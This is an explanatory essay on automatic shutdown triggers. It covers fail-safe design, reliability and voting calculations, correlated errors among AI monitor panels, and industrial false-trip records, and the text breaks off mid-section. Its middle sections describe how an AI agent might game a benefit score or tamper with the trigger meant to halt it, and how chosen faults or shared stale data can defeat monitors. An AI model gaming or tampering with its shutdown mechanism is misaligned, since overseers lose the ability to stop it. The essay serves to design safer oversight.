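# Automatic Shutdown Triggers for AI: Failing Safe, False Trips and Tampering

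## What shutdown triggers do and how they can fail

An automatic shutdown trigger stops a system when a set condition holds or a required signal is missing, without waiting for anyone to give the order. Refineries, chemical plants and trains depend on such triggers, and US policymakers have recently proposed "kill switches" for artificial intelligence. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) compare these to the emergency systems that halt an industrial process when hazardous conditions appear. A kill switch may still leave the decision to a person, whereas the designers of an automatic trigger have to decide in advance when it should stop the system.

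### The train air brake

George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, which ASME's *#273 Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake* dates to 1869 and 1872, is a simple example of a shutdown trigger. A pipe runs the length of the train, and compressors on the locomotive keep the air in it at about 90 pounds per square inch (psi). That pressure holds the brakes off. Each car has reservoirs of compressed air and a control valve. When the pressure in the pipe falls, the valve lets air from the car's reservoirs into a cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels.

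The pipe therefore works as a signal line, as the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder (R19C0015)* (2022) explains. A controlled fall in pressure brings ordinary braking, and an abrupt one brings all the braking force available. If the hoses between two cars come apart, the pipe empties, the loss of pressure travels along the train at 900 to 950 feet per second, and the cars brake as hard as they can. Nobody has to do anything. (Small leaks do not have this effect, because the locomotive feeds in enough air to make up for ordinary leakage.)

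Engineers divide a trigger into a sensor, which measures something; decision logic, which compares the measurement with a rule; and a final element, which physically carries out the stop. In a chemical plant these might be a pressure gauge, a small computer and a shutoff valve. On a freight car, the control valve is both the sensor and the decision logic. It responds to the difference between the pressure in the brake pipe and the pressure in the car's own reservoir, and releases the brakes only when the pipe pressure is 1.5 to 2 psi higher. The brake cylinder and brake shoes are the final element. A fault in any of the three parts can make the whole trigger fail.

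The older "straight" air brake worked the other way round. The driver sent compressed air down the pipe to apply the brakes, so if a hose burst or the train parted, the braking power was lost (The New Zealand Railways Magazine, 1926). Rausand and Lundteigen (2017), safety engineers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give general names for the two designs. A de-energize-to-trip design stops the system by removing power, so a power cut has the same effect as a stop command. An energize-to-trip design stops the system by applying power, so a power cut leaves it running with no way to stop it.

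In American railway law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Principle, closed circuit* (1968) describes a normally energised circuit that, when it loses current, puts whatever it controls into "its most restrictive condition". Another section of the Code requires this fail-safe design for all control circuits that affect the safety of train operation.

### Missed trips, false trips and the safe state

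A demand is a situation in which the trigger ought to act. A missed trip occurs when the trigger does not act on a demand, and engineers call the fault behind it a dangerous failure. A false trip, which engineers also call a spurious trip, occurs when the trigger acts without a demand. A straight air brake with a burst hose will miss the next demand. An automatic brake that stops an otherwise sound train because one hose has worked loose is harder to classify, since a train with a loose hose arguably ought to stop. Whether an event counts as a false trip depends on what the designers meant the trigger to catch, so they need to decide that before anyone can count errors.

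Both kinds of error are defined on the assumption that the trigger brings the system to a safe state, the condition in which it can do least harm. This state is not always "off". Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of a valve, which is usually safe when closed, because the flow stops, but safe when open if the danger is pressure building up. A traffic signal needs power to show red in every direction, so cutting its power would be the wrong response to a fault. Many modern aircraft are almost impossible to fly without their automatic systems, which therefore have to keep working through a fault. In such cases, a safe stop depends on a fallback, the arrangement that takes over the work when the system stops, and without one there may be no safe state.

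A trigger is fail safe when its designers have arranged for a fault in the trigger to bring the system to its safe state. The term covers only faults the designers had in mind, such as a loss of power, a sensor reading outside its possible range, or a frozen output. Rausand and Lundteigen say that it cannot cover every fault, though people often use it as if it did.

That limit was central to an accident in British Columbia. On the evening of 3 February 2019, a train of 112 loaded grain cars was gaining too much speed on Field Hill, a long descent with an average grade of 2.2%, in temperatures below −25 °C. The crew made an emergency brake application, and the train stopped. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation safety investigation report R19C0015*, air then leaked from the brake cylinders for about three hours, and the cold made the leakage worse.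 The brakes had been about 60% effective during the descent, but by the end of those three hours they had less than 40% of their theoretical force. At 00:42 the train began to creep forward by itself. It reached 53 mph and derailed on a curve, killing the three members of the relief crew.

Westinghouse's design signals a stop by letting air out of the pipe, so a leak in the pipe applies the brakes. But the force on the wheels comes from stored pressure, and a leak from the cylinder releases the brakes. The train had passed a brake test at about −26 °C before it left Calgary, but that test only confirms that the brakes apply and release, and doesn't measure how well they hold. With some nine miles of steep descent still ahead, stopping the 15,000-ton train was safe only if something could keep it stationary. The Canadian government afterwards ordered crews to apply hand brakes immediately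 after an emergency stop on a steep grade, and the board recommended automatic parking brakes.

### Two ways to fail deadly

The term "fail deadly" comes from nuclear strategy, where planners may want a force to fail this way. A government needs its nuclear weapons always to be usable when it orders their use, and never otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never problem. This is hard to ensure when an attack cuts communications or kills the leaders. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) describes two ways of preparing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for such an attack. A force fails safe if the people holding the weapons cannot use them without orders from the centre, and fails deadly if they can. Narang also records the opposite fear, that a force will "fail impotent" and leave the state unable to retaliate.

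Britain's missile submarines are fail deadly only in the sense that losing contact with the government does not disarm them. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the submarine commanders, to be opened only if a devastating strike appears to have destroyed the government. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who once oversaw this policy area, notes that the submarines have no electronic or physical locks that need a code from outside. An enemy therefore cannot count on escaping retaliation by destroying London, whatever the letter says. Nothing launches automatically, and the commander must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter.

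A shutdown trigger can be fail-deadly in two distinct ways, although nobody builds one to fail deadly as a deterrent.

One way a trigger can fail is by breaking silently, so that it doesn't stop the hazard. With the straight air brake, for example, a driver might not learn that the hose had burst until trying to brake. Silent failures matter most in systems that are rarely needed, because these can stay broken for a long time with no outward sign. Rausand and Lundteigen call a safety system "low-demand" if it is needed less than about once a year, and they include car airbags in this class. Reliability engineers have formulas for the risk that builds up between tests of such systems.

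A trigger can also work correctly and cause harm because the stop itself is dangerous. When an oil well is being drilled, a stack of heavy valves called a blowout preventer sits on top, ready to cut through whatever is inside and seal the hole. Rausand and Lundteigen explain why it might be wrong for this device to act on a loss of power. If the well is in trouble, the crew may first need to move pipes and tools out of the way or try heavier drilling mud, and an accidental activation could leave them worse off. Engineers may therefore choose the energize-to-trip design here, even though it looked clearly inferior on a train. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, makes a similar point about chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Even the red button beside an escalator can injure riders if someone presses it needlessly. Industry has records of stops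 that did real damage. For AI, Feldgoise and colleagues expect broader stops to cause more collateral damage, so disconnecting a whole data centre would do more harm than disconnecting a single chip.

The remedies for these two problems conflict. A trigger that stops the system by removing power guards well against silent breakage, because a cut wire or an empty pipe also halts the system. These extra stops are well worth accepting where stopping does little harm, as is usually the case for a train on level track, but where a stop can kill, they add to the danger. So before asking whether a trigger is fail safe, one has to know what happens to the people who depend on the system in the hours after it stops.

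### Stopping on danger and stopping without proof of benefit

Most industrial triggers fire when they detect danger. For example, a plant shuts down if the pressure in a vessel exceeds a limit or gas reaches a detector. Otherwise, it is allowed to keep running.

A benefit condition reverses the presumption by letting a system run only while its measured benefit meets a set standard. If the evidence of benefit is too weak or does not arrive, the system stops. The air brake also needs a continuing signal to stay off. Engineers call such a recurring permission a stay-alive signal, and software and chips can use the same idea. But the air in the brake pipe shows only that the pipe is whole and the driver is not braking, while a benefit condition requires evidence that the system is worth running.

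A benefit condition shuts a system down when it stops being useful, so nobody has to list the dangers in advance. It will stop a system that has become useless for reasons nobody foresaw, whereas a danger trigger can catch only what its designers thought to measure. But a system can do good and harm at once, and a score that counts only the good will stay high throughout. Benefit is also hard to measure directly. A boiler's safety valve responds to the same pressure that would burst the boiler, while a benefit score is nearly always a proxy for what people care about. And if the system must stop whenever evidence is missing, any gap in the data could cause a false trip.

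### A hospital scheduling agent

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that can carry out multi-step tasks by itself, to schedule its staff. The agent assigns shifts based on leave requests, sickness reports and forecasts of patient numbers. It runs on a licence that lasts 24 hours. Each day a separate program estimates how many staff hours the agent has saved compared with scheduling by hand, and renews the licence if the estimate is above a set minimum. If the estimate is too low or missing, the licence lapses and the agent can no longer change the schedule. The fallback is for ward managers to schedule shifts by hand.

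The program that estimates hours saved is the sensor, the comparison with the floor is the decision logic, and whatever withdraws the agent's access when the licence runs out is the final element. If the measuring program crashes, the arrangement fails safe in theory, because the licence isn't renewed without an estimate. But the safe state requires both that the agent is off and that ward managers can fill the next day's shifts. If the managers have not made a schedule by hand for two years, or the current sickness list exists only in the agent's files, a lapse on the Friday of a holiday weekend could leave wards short of nurses even though the trigger worked exactly as specified.

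If the measuring program instead keeps reporting last month's figure, the licence renews every day whatever the agent does. The 24-hour limit does not protect against this silent failure, because it applies only when an estimate is missing, not when it is wrong. Even with a working sensor, the licence period limits how quickly the agent can be shut down. If the agent's benefit collapses at a random moment in the day and the next estimate detects it, the agent will still run for another twelve hours on average.

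A trigger can also fail when all its parts work. The agent may save many staff hours by producing schedules quickly, but those schedules may leave the night shift dangerously short of staff. The trigger does not trip because staff hours saved stay above the floor. The hospital would have to change the trigger's condition rather than its hardware, perhaps by adding a separate danger trigger for understaffed wards.

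### When the system can model its trigger

So far the scheduling agent has resembled a boiler with an unusually awkward gauge, but the two differ in one way that affects everything engineering experience can teach about AI. A boiler does not model its safety valve, which may rust or jam, but never because the boiler would run longer that way. As Perez puts it, a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable AI agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it.

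The hospital's agent could affect its trigger by gaming or tampering. Gaming means raising the measured score without raising the benefit it represents, for instance by favouring the kinds of schedule change that the estimate credits most generously. Tampering means altering the trigger, its sensors or its records. An agent can game the score without any notion of a licence, and the hospital's engineers may themselves select for gaming if they keep adjusting the agent towards whatever earns a higher estimate. To tamper deliberately, the agent would need some representation of the trigger, an objective that continuing to run would serve, and access to the parts it would alter.

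Either route undermines the assumption, usually safe for boilers and trains, that a trigger fails for reasons unrelated to any demand for it to act, such as wear or cold. Under that assumption, a trigger that is out of order one day in a hundred will miss about one demand in a hundred. If an agent can influence the score, failures and demands may coincide, because gaming makes the most difference on days when the agent has stopped doing good and an accurate estimate would end its licence. A trigger could pass every routine test on other days and still miss most of the demands that matter.

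## Reliability calculations: missed trips, false trips and voting

Before building a trigger, engineers can estimate how often it will err if its faults are independent of the demands on it. Process-safety engineers, who work on refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms, do this under two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to the process industry.

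They measure missed trips by the probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that a trigger, at a given moment, has a fault that would keep it from acting. Vatn (2022) points out in *TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes on reliability, that the name is slightly misleading, because the probability is the same whether or not a demand occurs. It amounts to the share of time the trigger is out of order. If demands come once in five years and the trigger is out of order 1% of the time, a missed trip will occur about once in 500 years on average.

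IEC 61508 sorts triggers into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by their average probability of failure on demand. SIL 1 runs from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 ends at 0.00001. For triggers with frequent demands, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead, because the next demand will probably arrive before anyone has found and repaired the fault.

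The spurious trip rate is the number of false trips per hour or per year. IEC 61508 classes the faults that cause false trips as safe failures because they normally bring the plant to its safe state, but Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the counterexample of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. IEC 61511 requires designers to state a maximum allowable false-trip rate for every safety function. According to Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, engineers often ignore this requirement, and neither standard gives a formula for the rate. Ye thinks this neglect harms safety as well as production, because operators who no longer trust a trigger may bypass it, and every needless shutdown leads to a restart, during which people can make mistakes.

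### One sensor and a yearly test

Engineers look for the hidden faults behind silent failures with proof tests, in which they try to set off the trigger at fixed intervals and check that it acts. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide from the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives two examples of such faults, a switch whose contacts have welded shut and a valve that has jammed open.

Let λ be the rate at which a sensor develops dangerous faults that its own diagnostics don't detect, and τ the interval between proof tests. Assuming that each test finds every fault and leaves the sensor as good as new, the probability of a hidden fault is zero right after a test. After a time t it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is about λt when λt is small. The probability therefore rises linearly from zero to λτ and drops back to zero at the next test, so its average is half the peak, λτ/2.

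If a shutdown trigger develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one in fifty years of service, and is tested yearly, its average probability of failing on demand is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, which is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Testing it twice as often would halve that probability.

### Voting

A plant can also fit two sensors and stop when either reports danger, which engineers call one-out-of-two voting. This arrangement misses a demand only if both sensors have hidden faults at once. The probability of that at time t is (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3, or about 0.00013, over the test interval.

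Multiplying the two sensors' averages gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is too low. Both sensors are most likely to be out of order late in the interval, so their failures tend to coincide even when neither affects the other. Vatn calculates that testing the sensors half an interval apart, instead of on the same day, cuts the correct figure by 38%, to about 0.00008.

Under two-out-of-two voting, the plant stops only if both sensors signal danger, so a hidden fault in either one is enough to cause a missed trip. The probability of such a fault at time t is about 2λt, which averages λτ, or 0.02, twice the average for a single sensor.

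Two-out-of-three voting stops the plant when any two of three sensors signal a shutdown, so it misses a trip only if at least two sensors have hidden faults. Three different pairs of sensors could fail, so the probability of a missed trip is (λτ)², or 0.0004, which is three times the one-out-of-two figure.

For false trips, suppose each sensor sends a false signal once in ten years (a rate s of 0.1 a year) and staff notice and repair the sensor within 0.01 years (r), a little under four days. With one sensor, every false signal stops the plant, so the false-trip rate is s. With one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can stop the plant, so the rate doubles to 2s. If both sensors must agree, a false signal from one causes a false trip only if the other also sends one before the repair. The probability of that is about sr, so the rate falls to 2s × sr = 2s²r. With two-out-of-three voting, any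 of the three sensors can send the first false signal and either of the other two can send the second, so the rate is 3s × 2sr = 6s²r.

| Votes needed to stop | Probability of a missed trip | In the example | False trips per year | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | λτ/2 | 0.01 | s | 0.1 (one in 10 years) |
| One of two | (λτ)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2s | 0.2 (one in 5 years) |
| Two of two | λτ | 0.02 | 2s²r | 0.0002 (one in 5,000 years) |
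| Two of three | (λτ)² | 0.0004 | 6s²r | 0.0006 (one in about 1,700 years) |

With a fixed number of sensors, more protection against missed trips means less protection against false trips. If k of n sensors must agree before the plant stops, the system can tolerate n − k sensors with hidden faults and k − 1 false signals. These tolerances always add up to n − 1. Two sensors can therefore tolerate one hidden fault or one false signal, but not both. Two-out-of-three voting tolerates one of each, which is why it is popular where plants can accept neither error. It still misses three times as many demands as one-out-of-two voting, and trips falsely three times as often as two-out-of-two.

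### When one cause disables every sensor

The formulas so far assume that sensors fail independently. In practice, one technician may miscalibrate all three, or salt air may corrode them all. False trips can also have a shared cause. Lundteigen and Rausand mention flame detectors that respond to nearby welding, and three detectors facing the same welder will all vote to stop.

Engineers usually describe such common-cause failures with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a sensor's failures that also disable all its partners. The method goes back to an engineer named Fleming, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508. The shared part of the failure rate, βλ, behaves like a single sensor, because extra copies are no help against it. Only the remainder benefits from voting. For two-out-of-three voting this gives

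βλτ/2 + [(1 − β)λτ]².

If β is 10%, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.018², or about 0.0003. The total is about 0.0013, more than three times the original figure, and the trigger drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2. With one-out-of-two voting, the figure also rises, from 0.00013 to 0.0011. At a β of 100%, the total is 0.01, the same as for a single sensor.

A fourth or fifth sensor would do nothing about the shared part, but more frequent tests would. In this example one sensor tested every month has an average of about 0.0008, which beats three sensors tested once a year. (That assumes testing itself does no damage, and badly done maintenance is one of the common causes.)

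Shared causes have an even greater effect on false trips. If 10% of false signals come from a shared cause, two-out-of-three voting produces a false trip about once in 95 years, instead of once in 1,700. Beta, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause, can differ between missed trips and false trips. For example, a stuck actuator can prevent several valves from closing when needed but can't cause a false trip.

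*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives generic β values of about 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment. Field data suggest that these are too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures by cause. They proposed values between 11% for pressure safety valves and 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures at all in certain kinds of equipment. With the 15% that Hauge and colleagues propose for gas and fire detectors, the two-out-of-three figure would be about 0.0018.

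The beta factor is also a simplification because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every sensor. Two failures are enough to defeat two-out-of-three voting, so a cause that disables only two sensors defeats it too. A method from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF accounts for such causes by doubling the shared part for this arrangement, which raises the result for the example with a β of 10% to 0.0023.

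### Several AI monitors

An AI developer might copy the two-out-of-three design by having three language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) read an agent's logs, and stopping the agent if two of them report a problem. The voting calculations still apply, but the test-interval calculations mostly don't. A pressure sensor works until it breaks, whereas a language model misses a problem because it misjudges that kind of input, and it will misjudge it just as badly the day after a test. Engineers call such built-in faults systematic. Vatn notes that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures. The SINTEF method adds a separate term for failures that do not depend on testing.

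If each monitor misses a given problem with probability p, and their errors are independent, a two-out-of-three vote misses it with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 0.2, the vote misses about 10% of problems, half as many as one monitor. When p is above one half, the vote misses more problems than one monitor does. Miss rates that high are realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared the automatic judge of a deployed food-ordering agent with a full human review of its conversations, and the judge had caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed. Three independent monitors that each miss 75% of problems would miss 84% of them by majority vote. Letting any single monitor stop the agent would reduce that to 42%, but a false alarm from any monitor would then stop the agent too.

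The errors are also not independent, and two copies of the same model are nearly equivalent to one monitor. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions. Both actually failed on 36.3%, so the second agent failed on about 92% of the missions where the first did. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they asked the same model again with some randomness in its answers, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00.

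Using models from different companies helps less than one would hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When errors are fairly rare, the correlation between two monitors' errors is close to a beta factor, so a correlation of 0.56 corresponds to a beta factor above 50%. That is well above any value Hauge and colleagues proposed for valves and detectors. The majority vote was wrong on 6.7% of the pairs, and the average judge on 8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 2%.

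A common measure of the loss is the number of independent judges a panel is equivalent to, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges with an average error correlation of ρ. The three models above are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges built from smaller models that anyone can download, and these were equivalent to about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.18. The judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. People disagree about many such items, which might explain some of the shared errors, but in Kohli's analysis the difficulty of the items accounted for only a small part of the shortfall.

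Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even across companies and designs. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate monitors still miss fewer problems, but two of them are more likely to miss the same ones.

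Adding monitors runs into a limit for the same reason. Li and Hai found that the errors of models from different families had correlations of about 0.58 to 0.60. (They estimate these on an underlying scale, which gives higher values than correlating the errors directly.) By their formula, if each monitor errs 20% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote of unlimited monitors would still err about 14% of the time. An average correlation can also hide how often all the models fail together. On one mathematics benchmark in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models were wrong at once about 2.5 times as often as a standard calculation from pairwise correlations predicted.

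### Monitors that read the same logs

Monitors can share evidence as well as training, and shared evidence may matter more. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects. In its simulation, an agent proposed changes to a computer system, such as restarting a job or deleting data, and two small language models checked each proposal. A change went ahead only if both approved. Some of the data were out of date, which made unsafe changes look safe.

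One checker approved 75.0% of the unsafe changes. Adding a second check by the same model, using the same data source, reduced this only to 74.2%. Using a different model for the second check reduced it to 62.9%. Keeping the same model but giving the second check an independent data source helped far more, reducing the approval rate to 33.3%. With both a different model and an independent source, the pair approved 22.9%.

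That last arrangement had the fewest missed trips but many false ones. The second model, reading the independent source, rejected 62.8% of the safe changes when it worked alone, and since either checker could block a change, the pair must have rejected at least as many. So many false trips would have made the system very frustrating to work with. These were small models, and the advantage of a separate source did not reappear when Zheng and colleagues tested questions about financial documents, so the exact percentages probably won't transfer to other monitors.

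*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) counts how many separate faults it would take to mislead enough reviewers to approve a bad action. If three of five reviewers must approve, and three of them read the same stale data feed, one fault is enough. The paper proves that the number of faults needed can stay at one however many reviewers there are, and that adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required can never increase it. Three monitors from different companies still have this weakness if they all read logs written by the agent.

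### When voting still helps

Correlated errors make voting less useful, but it can still help. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote many versions of the same program, and the versions shared faults. Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures on a million inputs to 131, from 387 for a single version.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied the beta factor and two-out-of-three voting directly to language models. Three models read official web pages on chemicals and listed the hazard warnings. Voting corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which one model failed, but the best of the three made no errors, so a developer who used that model alone would have done slightly better. Voting also did worse than the best single model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026),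 where a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right and the best model got 90.5%. Whether voting is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the developer can tell beforehand which model is best.

The vote failed in only one case. A call to one of the three models did not go through, so the program used the other two and counted a warning only if both reported it. One of them left a warning out, so the vote missed it. In the terms used for sensors, a fault had changed two-out-of-three voting to two-out-of-two without anyone deciding to make that change.

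The program that counts the votes can also fail, and adding monitors does not compensate for this. If it fails on 5% of demands, the whole system fails on at least 5%. In calculations by Tunctürk and colleagues, this failure rate removed most of the advantage of voting over the second-best model. A shutdown trigger for an AI agent similarly depends on the mechanism that withdraws the agent's access.

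A developer who wants several monitors should measure which ones fail together, because knowing which company made each model is a poor guide to this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. Mixing models of different strengths may help, since Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small downloadable ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to screen candidates without a set of known problems. They used an ordinary compression program to measure how many patterns two models' answers to open-ended questions shared. The pairs that shared the fewest patterns had about half as much correlated failure on ten other benchmarks as the pairs that shared the most.

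The number of votes needed for a shutdown should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, as it does in a chemical plant. In Li and Hai's tests, setting the threshold this way instead of defaulting to a majority reduced the average loss by about 13%, and also accounting for correlations brought the total reduction to about 16%. Most of the gain came from weighing the harm of a missed trip against that of a false one, which a developer can do without measuring any correlation.

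### Faults that someone chooses

Every figure in this section is an average over some mix of demands. Tunctürk and colleagues make this explicit by estimating the probability of failure separately for each kind of demand and weighting it by how often that kind occurs. If the mix changes, the overall figure changes even though the system is the same.

Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of ordinary problems but half of the problems of one rare kind. With that kind making up 1% of the test set, the measured miss rate is about 0.6%. This figure applies to the test set's mix of problems. If someone discovers the weakness and produces only the rare kind, the monitor will miss half of the problems. Training that rewards the agent whenever the monitor raises no alarm can have the same effect.

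Even an accidental change in the mix of faults can greatly raise the miss rate. Zheng and colleagues tuned a program that chose which checks to run, and it let through unsafe changes in 1.9% of tasks. When they left one family of faults out of the tuning and tested on that family, the rate was 16% to 26%.

Deliberate faults also undermine the case for redundancy. Two-out-of-three voting reaches 0.0004 because the formula squares a small number, which is justified only because two unrelated faults seldom coincide. Someone who causes both faults doesn't have to wait for them to coincide. Against such a person, the count that He and Yu propose is more informative than a probability because it measures how many separate things the person would have to corrupt, although it doesn't measure how hard each one is to corrupt.

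Periodic testing is still useful. The hospital in the earlier example could feed its licensing program a deliberately low estimate of hours saved and check that the scheduling agent loses its access. This would reveal a crashed process, a wrongly set minimum or a permission that nobody had revoked, so none of these faults could stay hidden for longer than one test interval. It would also reveal lasting tampering, provided that the test runs through the same parts as a real demand and the altered trigger does not respond differently to tests.

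Tests can also put a ceiling on the miss rate for a known mix of problems. If a monitor catches all of n problems drawn at random from that mix, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.01 takes about 300 problems, and showing one below 0.0004 takes about 7,500. Repeating the same problem doesn't count in full. Tunctürk and colleagues made 270 calls to their models, but with only nine chemicals, and they put the effective number of tests somewhere between 9 and 267. (Noise in the benefit data themselves is a separate source of error.)

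For chosen faults, the nearest thing to a proof test is to pay skilled people to look for inputs that the monitors miss. The developer can fix any weakness they find, but if they find none, other people or a longer search might still find one. The search has to be repeated whenever the developer replaces the agent or a monitor, including with a new version of a monitor's model, whereas a yearly test may be enough for a valve that stays the same.

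## Industrial records of false trips and harmful stops

Reliability formulas give the rate of false trips but not the damage each one does. Records from reactors, power grids, stock exchanges and railways are a better guide to the damage. In several of the worst cases, the trigger worked exactly as its designers had specified.

### Fewer reactor trips

When a nuclear reactor's protection system detects a safety problem, it automatically shuts the reactor down, usually by driving control rods rapidly into the core. Engineers call this a scram or a reactor trip. In *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also counts sudden shutdowns that operators trigger by hand.

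The US nuclear industry cut unplanned automatic shutdowns by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). In fiscal year 2007 the NRC recorded about 50 unplanned scrams at about 104 reactors, or about one per reactor every two years. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on a trade website, lists 760 scrams from 2011 to 2025, about 51 a year. The two counts may use different definitions, but most of the improvement seems to have come before 2007.

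US nuclear plants seem to have cut trips mostly by reducing the disturbances that set off the trigger, rather than by making the trigger less sensitive, which is easier but leads to more missed trips. Equipment failures forced reactors out of service 0.16 times per 1,000 operating hours in fiscal 1999 and 0.08 times in 2008, and unplanned changes in power fell by about 40% over the same period. *Initiating Event Rates* (2023), a statistical review from Idaho National Laboratory, found that general transients (broadly, the ordinary upsets that end in a trip) were still becoming rarer between 2013 and 2022 at pressurized-water reactors, the most common US type.

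If plants had instead made their triggers less sensitive, we would expect serious events to become more common. The NRC reports that the average number of significant events per year has been almost zero for more than 25 years. This is reassuring, but such events are so rare that a modest loss of protection might not show up in the figures.

Counting trips can also discourage necessary ones. GlobalSpec reported that the NRC moved the Callaway reactor in Missouri to closer oversight after three unplanned scrams in nine months, combined with low operating hours. The NRC's main indicator counts manual scrams as well as automatic ones, so an operator who shuts a reactor down early as a precaution makes the plant's record worse. Riti (2026) writes in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that the NRC replaced an older indicator, which had raised concerns about its effect on operators' decisions,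 among other problems. That indicator covered scrams in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. These are especially serious because a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it must be cooled as well as shut down to be safe.

Over the past five years, reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to full power after a scram. Customers rarely notice, because other power stations on the grid supply the missing electricity.

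### Relays that spread a blackout

The power grid also has automatic triggers. A relay at each end of a high-voltage line divides the voltage by the current to get the apparent impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the apparent impedance drops. If the impedance stays low enough for long enough, the relay opens a circuit breaker and disconnects the line.

Engineers give each relay three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and acts at once. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and acts after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and acts after one or two seconds, as a backup in case equipment further away fails to clear a fault.

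On 14 August 2003, several power lines in northern Ohio touched trees and disconnected, but the utility's operators did not know because their alarm system had failed. Each loss pushed more current through the remaining lines. At 16:05:57, a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, a main route into northern Ohio. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating at a low voltage, which produced the same low impedance as a distant fault, although the line had no short circuit.

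Over the next five minutes, thirteen more major lines tripped in the same way, some of them tripped by zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach as far as zone 3. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had gone offline, and tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

These were false trips in the sense that the lines didn't have the faults the relays were meant to detect. But every relay worked as its owner had set it, so a proof test would have found nothing wrong.

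The relays also acted much sooner than they needed to. An overloaded line's wires heat up and sag over many minutes, and one Ohio line lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. Investigators thought that if the other lines had held for even 15 minutes, operators might have recognised the problem and cut off some customers to save the rest. They concluded that the relays greatly expanded the blackout but didn't cause it.

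Automatic disconnection also helped contain the damage. Line trips separated most of New England from the unstable area, and most of the region kept its power, partly because automatic equipment quickly cut off enough customers to bring demand down to the remaining supply. The investigators' modelling suggested that similar equipment in north-east Ohio, triggered by low voltage, might have reduced or prevented the later overloads. Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 relays on their largest lines, and North American reliability standards later required owners to set relays so that heavy load alone does not trip a line.

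### China's four-day circuit breaker

On the grid, each stop increased the load on neighbouring lines. In a stock market, even the prospect of a stop can change how people behave.

At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

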